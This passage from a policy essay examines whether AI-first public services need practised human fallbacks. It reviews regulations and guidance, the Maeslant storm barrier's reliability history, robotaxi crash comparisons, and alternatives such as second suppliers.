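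The map has to include people and information as well as technology. If the benefits office followed these rules, it might set a limit of two working days for urgent claims. It would then list the caseworkers, files, logins and suppliers it needs to meet that limit, and test what happens when its AI supplier becomes unavailable. If staff decided only 84 urgent claims a day while 100 arrived, waits would soon exceed the limit and the office would have to improve its fallback. The same office could meet every supervision duty in the AI Act without discovering the problem.

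Shelby writes that a bank or other financial firm can have an AI system that is accurate, fair and well supervised, yet have no way to continue if its supplier withdraws the model. He thinks firms overlook this partly because AI governance specialists check the model while resilience teams plan for outages, and the two groups rarely share a list of what the firm depends on. He offers no survey to show how common this is.

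The Treasury can also designate "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system, and bring them under direct supervision. Shelby cites expectations that large AI and cloud companies will be among them. Direct supervision could reveal that many firms depend on one model, which no single firm can see. Public authorities have no equivalent general regime for the AI they share.

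Even these rules don't require a manual fallback. A bank that can switch to another company's model within its tolerance doesn't have to keep staff who can do the work by hand. Firms can therefore choose the cheapest reliable solution, but how well it works depends on whether their scenarios include both models failing together. Firms also set their own tolerances, and a generous tolerance makes a weak fallback look adequate.

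### Guidance on AI in operational technology

In December 2025, nine agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, joint guidance on AI that controls or monitors physical equipment. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, led the work with its Australian counterpart. The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails.

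They recommend training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a temperature sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. Operators should write clear procedures for working with the AI and for stepping in. Every process that uses AI should have a failsafe that can revert to traditional automation or manual operation. Operators should decide in advance how poorly the AI can perform before they return to a system without it, and their incident plans should include ways to bypass or replace it.

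The agencies advise operators to ask, before buying a product, whether it can work on site without a constant connection to the supplier, and to agree a contract that lets them disable AI features under set conditions. This would help a utility isolate itself for three months, as Australia's CI Fortify guidance recommends. The agencies also conclude that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such equipment.

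The guidance has two weaknesses as a plan for AI-first services. It is written for AI added to existing systems, which have manual controls and skills to fall back on. The agencies also claim that human oversight keeps people trained for an emergency. This may be true if operators make real decisions, but Bainbridge's argument and later experiments give little reason to think that people who mainly watch the system will stay trained.

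None of the guidance is binding, and its disclaimer states that all action under it is voluntary. However, an investigator might later ask a utility why it had disregarded a published warning.

### The right to reach a person

In October 2022 the White House published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of five principles for automated systems. Under the principle on human alternatives and fallback, people should be able to opt out of an automated system where appropriate, and to reach a person if it fails, makes an error or produces a decision they want to contest. Organisations should train the staff who provide this help and keep it available for as long as they use the system. The Blueprint was never binding and is now mainly of historical interest.

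In 2024 the Office of Management and Budget, which sets rules for federal agencies, required them to let people opt out of certain AI in favour of a human where practicable. The Trump administration replaced that policy in April 2025 with memorandum M-25-21, which dropped the general opt-out. The memorandum covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must train the people who use such AI, oversee it, and offer timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. They must also provide a failsafe where practicable, and stop using AI that doesn't meet the minimum standards unless a senior official grants a waiver. As with Article 26 of the AI Act, an agency could therefore have to switch off an AI system without having enough staff to do its work.

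In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. If such a decision is based on a contract or consent, the person affected can demand human intervention. A benefits office would probably rely instead on a national law that authorises automated decisions, and that law must contain suitable safeguards.

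In June 2022, in cases about residence permits, France's highest administrative court ruled that the government could make online applications compulsory, but only if it preserved normal access to the service. For these permits, the government had to help people who struggled with the website and provide another way to apply for those who still couldn't because of how the website was designed or worked.

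A manual fallback helps in an outage only if it doesn't depend on the same system. A clerk who types a paper form into the website's database gives someone without a computer a fair chance to apply, but can't enter the form when the database is down.

Rights of this kind also protect people one at a time. If 2% of claimants at the benefits office ask for a person to decide their claim, two caseworkers can handle the resulting 20 claims a day. The office could respect the right for ten years and still not know how to cope when all 1,000 claims need a person on the same day.

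### What no instrument covers

The table compares what each instrument requires of the people in a manual fallback.

| Instrument | Binding? | A person present | Competent | Numerous enough | Practised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 at the earliest | Yes, to oversee | Yes, to oversee | Only for remote biometric identification | No |
| NIS2 | Yes | No | In cybersecurity | No | Not in manual work |
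| Critical Entities Resilience Directive | Yes | Not explicitly | Operators must consider training | Not explicitly | Operators must consider exercises |
| Commission guidelines on that directive | No | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended, without a figure | Plan testing recommended |
| UK financial resilience rules | Yes | Only if the tolerance depends on it | Only if the tolerance depends on it | Only if the tolerance depends on it | Scenario testing |
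| Guidance on AI in operational technology | No | Recommended | Recommended | No | Training, but no schedule of manual drills |
| Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights | No | Recommended | Recommended | Only that help be timely | No |
| M-25-21 | Yes, for federal agencies | Yes, for oversight and review | Yes, to use the AI | No | No |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes | For some decisions | Not explicitly | No | No |
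| French ruling on residence permits | Yes | A substitute for the website | No | No | No |

None of the binding instruments in the table requires an AI-first service to keep enough practised people to run it without its AI. Some older industries have stricter rules: the US nuclear regulator expects independent manual controls, and North America's grid operators must test their backup control centres every year under EOP-008. Both rules were developed for services that people already knew how to run, and neither applies to a benefits office or a robotaxi fleet. Governments can also act after a failure, as China did when it stopped issuing permits for driverless cars, but that doesn't create a fallback for the cars already on the road.

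The laws and guidance also don't require an authority to measure how well people can do the work before an AI-first service opens. Without that baseline, a regulator trying to enforce a minimum level of skill would have nothing to compare the staff with.

Laws and official guidance also don't set a minimum output that a public service must maintain while its AI is off. Perez proposes such a duty, which would change the incentives under Article 26 because an authority would have to prepare for a suspension before it needed one. The minimum would have to differ between services, since an emergency call can't wait as long as a parking permit application.

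An authority can adopt most of these measures without a new law. But it can't give itself the legal power to make provisional payments or sign awards by hand, and legislators are unlikely to grant that power once an outage has begun.

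## When is a human fallback the wrong safeguard?

None of the binding rules on AI requires an authority to keep enough practised staff to run a service by hand, and in some services such a rule would do harm. Staff may be slower than the machine or make more mistakes, and keeping them on standby costs money. Managers may also blame them for failures that nobody in that job could have prevented.

The designers of the Maeslant barrier, which protects the Rotterdam area from storm surges, distrusted human judgement so much that they gave a computer full control, including the decision to close the barrier. Dutch engineers have since spent more than two decades estimating how well this works. The barrier's software follows fixed rules, so any lesson for AI is an inference, but its designers planned for automatic operation from the start.

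### The Maeslant barrier

The barrier has two floating gates, each 210 metres long, which normally rest in docks on opposite banks so that ships can reach the port. When the computer predicts that the water at Rotterdam will reach 3 metres above the Dutch reference level, it selects the best time to close the gates. The control systems then float them into the river and sink them onto the bed. About two million people are behind the barrier, according to *Assessing Unaccounted Events and Their Possible Impact* (Waasdorp, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology.

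*Lessons learned in the application of formal methods*, by Goorden, van de Mortel-Fronczak and colleagues, explains that the designers left people out because their analysis had shown that human decision-making in critical situations made the barrier less reliable. Employees of Rijkswaterstaat, the government agency that runs the barrier, co-wrote the paper.

A short formula shows when this reasoning holds. People who can intervene will rescue some closures that would have failed, but they may also spoil some that would have worked:

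chance of failure with people = p × (1 − r) + (1 − p) × h

Here p is the chance that the machine fails on its own, r is the share of those failures that people rescue, and h is the chance that they spoil a closure that was going well. The original requirement allowed the barrier to fail to close at most once in 1,000 times, so p = 0.001. If people rescue nine failures in ten (r = 0.9), they improve the result only if they spoil fewer than about one good closure in 1,100, which would be hard to guarantee with a tired team in a storm.

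But the barrier did not meet its reliability requirement, according to *Achterlandstudie Maeslantkering*, a Rijkswaterstaat report (Bijl, 2006). The latest analysis put the chance of failure at up to 1 in 100 for the coming winter, which external reviewers considered realistic and achievable, though the improvement programme meant to reach that figure was still under way. Bijl calculated that the change in the chance of failure from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 raised the water levels that dikes on the way to Rotterdam had to withstand by up to 20 centimetres.

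The legal limit is now 1 in 100, according to Adviescollege ICT-toetsing (2023), the board that reviews Dutch government computer projects. Failure to close is still the barrier's main weakness. *Optimizing Storm Surge Barrier Performance* (Mooyaart, 2025), a dissertation funded by Rijkswaterstaat, attributes more than 70% of Rotterdam's flood frequency to such failures.

People have since regained an important role. Mooyaart counts the formal inclusion of human recovery among the crucial improvements to the barrier's reliability. Engineers first identify the combinations of faults that would stop the gates from closing, then lower the estimated chance of failure wherever operators have a suitable procedure for fixing the fault.

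Waasdorp gives the chance of failure before this reduction as 0.07 in one place and 0.7 in another. Even the lower figure is seven times the legal limit, so people would have to rescue about six failures in seven for the barrier to comply. People are now worth having as a fallback largely because the machine proved less reliable than its designers hoped. With p = 0.07 and the same rescue rate of nine in ten, they make the barrier safer unless they spoil more than about one good closure in 15.

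An official notice in TED (2023), the European Union's journal of public tenders, describes an operational team that comes in for test closures and storms, follows the process and can intervene by hand. According to the notice, the team makes an important contribution to meeting the legal limit. When a delay in upgrading the control system made failure more likely, extra team members helped to compensate.

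The team's actual contribution is uncertain. Waasdorp found that nobody had checked the operators' assumed success rates against their performance. He used error rates from a handbook to estimate the effect of training, setting the chance of failure in the ordinary case at the legal limit of 0.01. It fell to 0.004 with highly trained operators and rose to 0.09 with poorly trained ones. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that a poorly trained fallback team could leave the barrier's chance of failure far above the legal limit.

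Experience can't settle the question soon. *Recurrence intervals for the closure of the Maeslant Barrier* (van den Brink and de Goederen, 2017) reports that the barrier closed only once in storm conditions between 1997 and 2016. Its first automatic closure at the normal water level came in December 2023, according to Rijkswaterstaat's *Stormvloedrapport 101 van 21 en 22 december 2023*. With one test closure a year, it would take about 300 years without a failure to be 95% confident that the barrier meets the 1-in-100 limit.

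Automation also didn't remove human error from the barrier, because an authority that automates control still depends on people for maintenance. In the Rijkswaterstaat presentation *Maeslant Barrier*, Walraven (2019) gives the example of someone tightening all the bolts too hard during maintenance. Waasdorp describes a pump that nobody tested after servicing it, so the fault came to light only when the barrier needed the pump.

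Vrancken, Van den Berg and Dos Santos Soares (2008), in *Human factors in system reliability*, concluded from the barrier's history that people cannot be excluded from operating such a system or from its decisions. Later evidence supports the conclusion about operation, but is weaker on decisions, because a team freeing a stuck door is doing a different task from a committee debating whether to close the barrier. The designers may have been right not to trust a committee with that decision.

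### When human drivers are the more dangerous choice

For robotaxis, the case against a human fallback rests on crash rates. In 2025, Waymo researchers led by Kristofer Kusano published a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles that the company's cars had driven without a human driver, up to January 2025. They estimated that the cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or death, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

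The difference is large, but the comparison has several limits:

- Waymo's own staff carried it out.
- Serious crashes are rare, so the 85% figure has a wide margin of error.
- American drivers average roughly one death per 80 million miles, so the distance was too short to compare deaths reliably.
- The human figures include drunk and exhausted drivers, and a sober professional taxi driver might do better.
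- The data end before the San Francisco blackout and the incidents that led California to bar Waymo from its freeways.

Crash rates also leave out some of the harm, such as an ambulance arriving 40 minutes late because a robotaxi blocked the road.

A regulator who suspends a robotaxi fleet should consider how its passengers will travel instead. In an invented example, a fleet drives 100,000 miles a day and has one injury crash per million miles, while human drivers have four. If all the passengers switch to cars with human drivers, each day of suspension adds 0.3 injury crashes on average. A one-day pause for a storm does little harm and might prevent more than it causes. A four-month suspension, like the one in Wuhan, would add about 36 crashes, or fewer if many passengers took the bus or stayed at home. Because the added crashes accumulate, a suspension should end once the company has fixed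 the fault and shown that the repair works.

### Idle staff and misplaced blame

The cost of a human fallback includes whatever else the authority could have bought with the money. NATS would have needed about 200 extra staff to replace most of its flight-planning software's capacity, and calling the manufacturer sooner might have achieved more.

A fallback can also exist mainly to give the public someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the human operator nearest to an automated system's failure may take the blame, even with little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's examples is Air France 447, whose pilots took over with poor information after the automation disconnected.

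In the benefits office, the authority might make one supervisor approve all 1,000 decisions a day. In a seven-and-a-half-hour working day, that leaves 27 seconds for each. The supervisor could not check a claimant's income in that time, but the supervisor's name would be on the letter when an award was wrong.

After an error, the authority should ask whether a competent person in the fallback job would have had the time, information and power to prevent it. If not, the authority should either change the job or abolish it, and hold the managers who designed the service responsible. If it abolishes the job, a claimant may find nobody who will answer for the decision. The authority can avoid this by naming a senior official who is responsible for the whole system and has the power to change it.

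### Choosing among the alternatives

If people are the wrong fallback, an authority can design the service to stop safely, switch to simpler automation or use a second AI supplier. The table compares these options with manual work.

| Fallback | Speed | What could disable it along with the AI | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in a safe state | Seconds | Loss of the power or sensors needed to stop | Users lose the service |
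| Simpler automation | Seconds, if it is already running | Shared sensors, data, network or power | Building it and keeping its rules up to date |
| Second AI supplier | Minutes if it is already connected, otherwise weeks or months | The same underlying model, cloud, data or login system | A second contract and regular testing |
| People | Minutes to days | Missing records, or an event that also increases demand | Wages and practice |

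A second supplier is the hardest alternative to assess from outside. *SoK*, a review of AI security in critical infrastructure (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), defines an AI supply chain as everything needed to build and run a system, from training data to cloud providers and update channels. It warns that an attack on one part can affect otherwise unconnected organisations. An authority with two AI contracts may therefore still depend on a single source of AI.

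**A flood barrier** has no position that is always safe. The sea can flood the city if the barrier stays open in a storm, but river water builds up behind it if it stays closed too long when the Rhine is high. Simpler automation should be the first fallback because it is predictable and engineers can test it thoroughly. A second AI would add little because it could not open a dock door whose motor had failed. A small, well-trained team could do that, and forecasts usually give the team time to arrive before the surge. People are therefore a good fallback for repairing and operating the equipment, even if they shouldn't routinely decide whether to close the barrier.

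A taxi fleet can stop if simple onboard automation can take each car to the kerb without a connection. The company also needs enough people to move the few cars that get stuck, but not a driver for every car. Stopping the fleet protects people on the road but strands passengers who have no other transport. A driverless metro stops less safely, as passengers stranded on Vancouver's SkyTrain found.

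A hospital needs different fallbacks for different tasks. If an AI ranks patients in the emergency department, nurses can do this by hand as long as they keep in practice. If an AI adjusts a machine every few seconds, a simple controller with fixed limits is a safer fallback than a nurse who has to run across the ward. A second AI could help read scans during a long outage if doctors have tested it on the hospital's own patients. The hospital can postpone routine operations, but it can't stop treating someone already in intensive care. Staff are the most important fallback here because they are already treating the patients, which also keeps much of their skill in use.

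**A benefits office** has more time, so it can combine all four. It can keep existing awards unchanged, use a simple program to calculate provisional payments for new claimants, and leave the urgent claims to the twelve staff. Deciding the other 880 claims a day by hand would take 88 more caseworkers and cost about £3.5 million a year. During a long outage, a second AI supplier would probably handle these claims for less money.

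Sharma and Pursiainen reach a similar conclusion about infrastructure in general. They accept full automation for routine or very fast tasks, but want people to set the goals, safety limits and thresholds for escalation in a crisis. This arrangement, which they call "human-in-command", requires people who understand the work well enough to set sensible limits, even if they couldn't do it at the machine's speed. That understanding is difficult to gain if nobody has ever done the work.

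### Does a human fallback keep the AI replaceable?

Supporters of human fallbacks reply that, even if the AI performs better than people every day, an authority that can't run the service without it can't readily switch it off, correct it or change supplier. They argue that the fallback is therefore worth keeping for the freedom it gives the authority, whether or not the AI ever breaks down.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), which addresses much larger dangers, argues that people don't permanently lose control just by delegating work to AI, since they may still have the right to decide, other options, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Likewise, an authority can delegate almost everything and remain in charge, but only if it has a real alternative.

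Suppose the benefits office's AI starts to get 10% of claims wrong, which is 100 a day. If the office has no other way to pay people, it may keep using the AI while it looks for a new supplier. If that takes three months, or 65 working days, the AI will issue 6,500 wrong decisions. If the office could switch to provisional payments and decide urgent claims by hand, it could stop using the AI on the day it found the problem.

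But the twelve staff alone don't make this possible, because most new claimants would get nothing without the provisional payments. The office can switch the system off only if it has a tolerable way to run the service the next morning, and much of that can be automatic.

Correcting or replacing the AI requires people who know what a good decision looks like. Suppose the office tries out a second AI alongside the first, and each gets 2% of claims wrong, or 20 a day. If they never make the same mistake, they will disagree on 40 claims, and staff can decide all 40 to find out which system was right. If the two systems share half of their errors, they will disagree on only 20 claims and give the same wrong answer on another 10. Comparing the systems won't reveal those 10, so staff would have to look for them by checking a sample of the claims on which both agree.

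The Maeslant barrier shows how hard replacement becomes when few people have this knowledge. According to Computable's *Logica beheert ict Europoortkering tot 2028* (2011), one company took on the maintenance of the decision system until 2028, under an extension of a 1998 contract. A separate system controls the gates. According to a Rijkswaterstaat document on TenderNed, the Dutch government's procurement site, that system reaches the end of its technical life in 2030 and no new system can replace it one for one.

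The engineers who wrote the decision system in the 1990s specified much of it in mathematical languages. That should have made the system easier to replace, but Goorden and colleagues report that few people in industry still understand those languages. The rules for closing the barrier were in ordinary text, which listed the steps but often not the reasons for them. When the researchers tried to rebuild part of the system, they had to ask experts why the steps were in that order.

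For example, they first assumed that the computer had to wait for the harbour control centre to confirm a message before letting water into the docks. The experts explained that if no confirmation arrives in time, the computer should issue a warning and carry on. A new supplier who copied the apparent rule could have built a barrier that stayed open because the control centre didn't reply.

Being able to operate the gates by hand would not have prevented this mistake. An authority needs people who can run a service and people who can explain its rules, and they may not be the same people. The second group can be fairly small, but the authority has to give them real work. Walraven notes that expertise in storm surge barriers is scarce and that people can often gain it only by taking part in operations. Kamps, van den Boomen and colleagues (2024), in *Intergenerational transfer of engineering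 expertise*, also call for more attention to what happens to such knowledge when nobody uses it for a long time.

The reply is therefore a good argument for keeping some skilled people, but not for keeping enough to run every service at full speed. How many an authority needs depends partly on when it can safely switch the AI off. Rijkswaterstaat can do major work on the barrier outside the storm season, but a hospital has patients all year.

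A second AI can replace the first if the problem lies with one supplier, such as an outage, a withdrawn model, a large price rise or a defect that the second model doesn't share. The second AI must already have its own access to up-to-date records, and staff must have tested it recently on real cases. The authority also needs a contract in place that lets it send the second supplier a full day's work at short notice.

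A second AI would not help if both systems depended on the same model or cloud, or were trained on the same flawed past decisions. It also would not help if a court ruled that a person must decide these claims, or if the authority suspected that any AI was unsuitable for the task. If nobody on the staff can recognise a wrong decision, the authority cannot tell whether changing supplier has improved the service.
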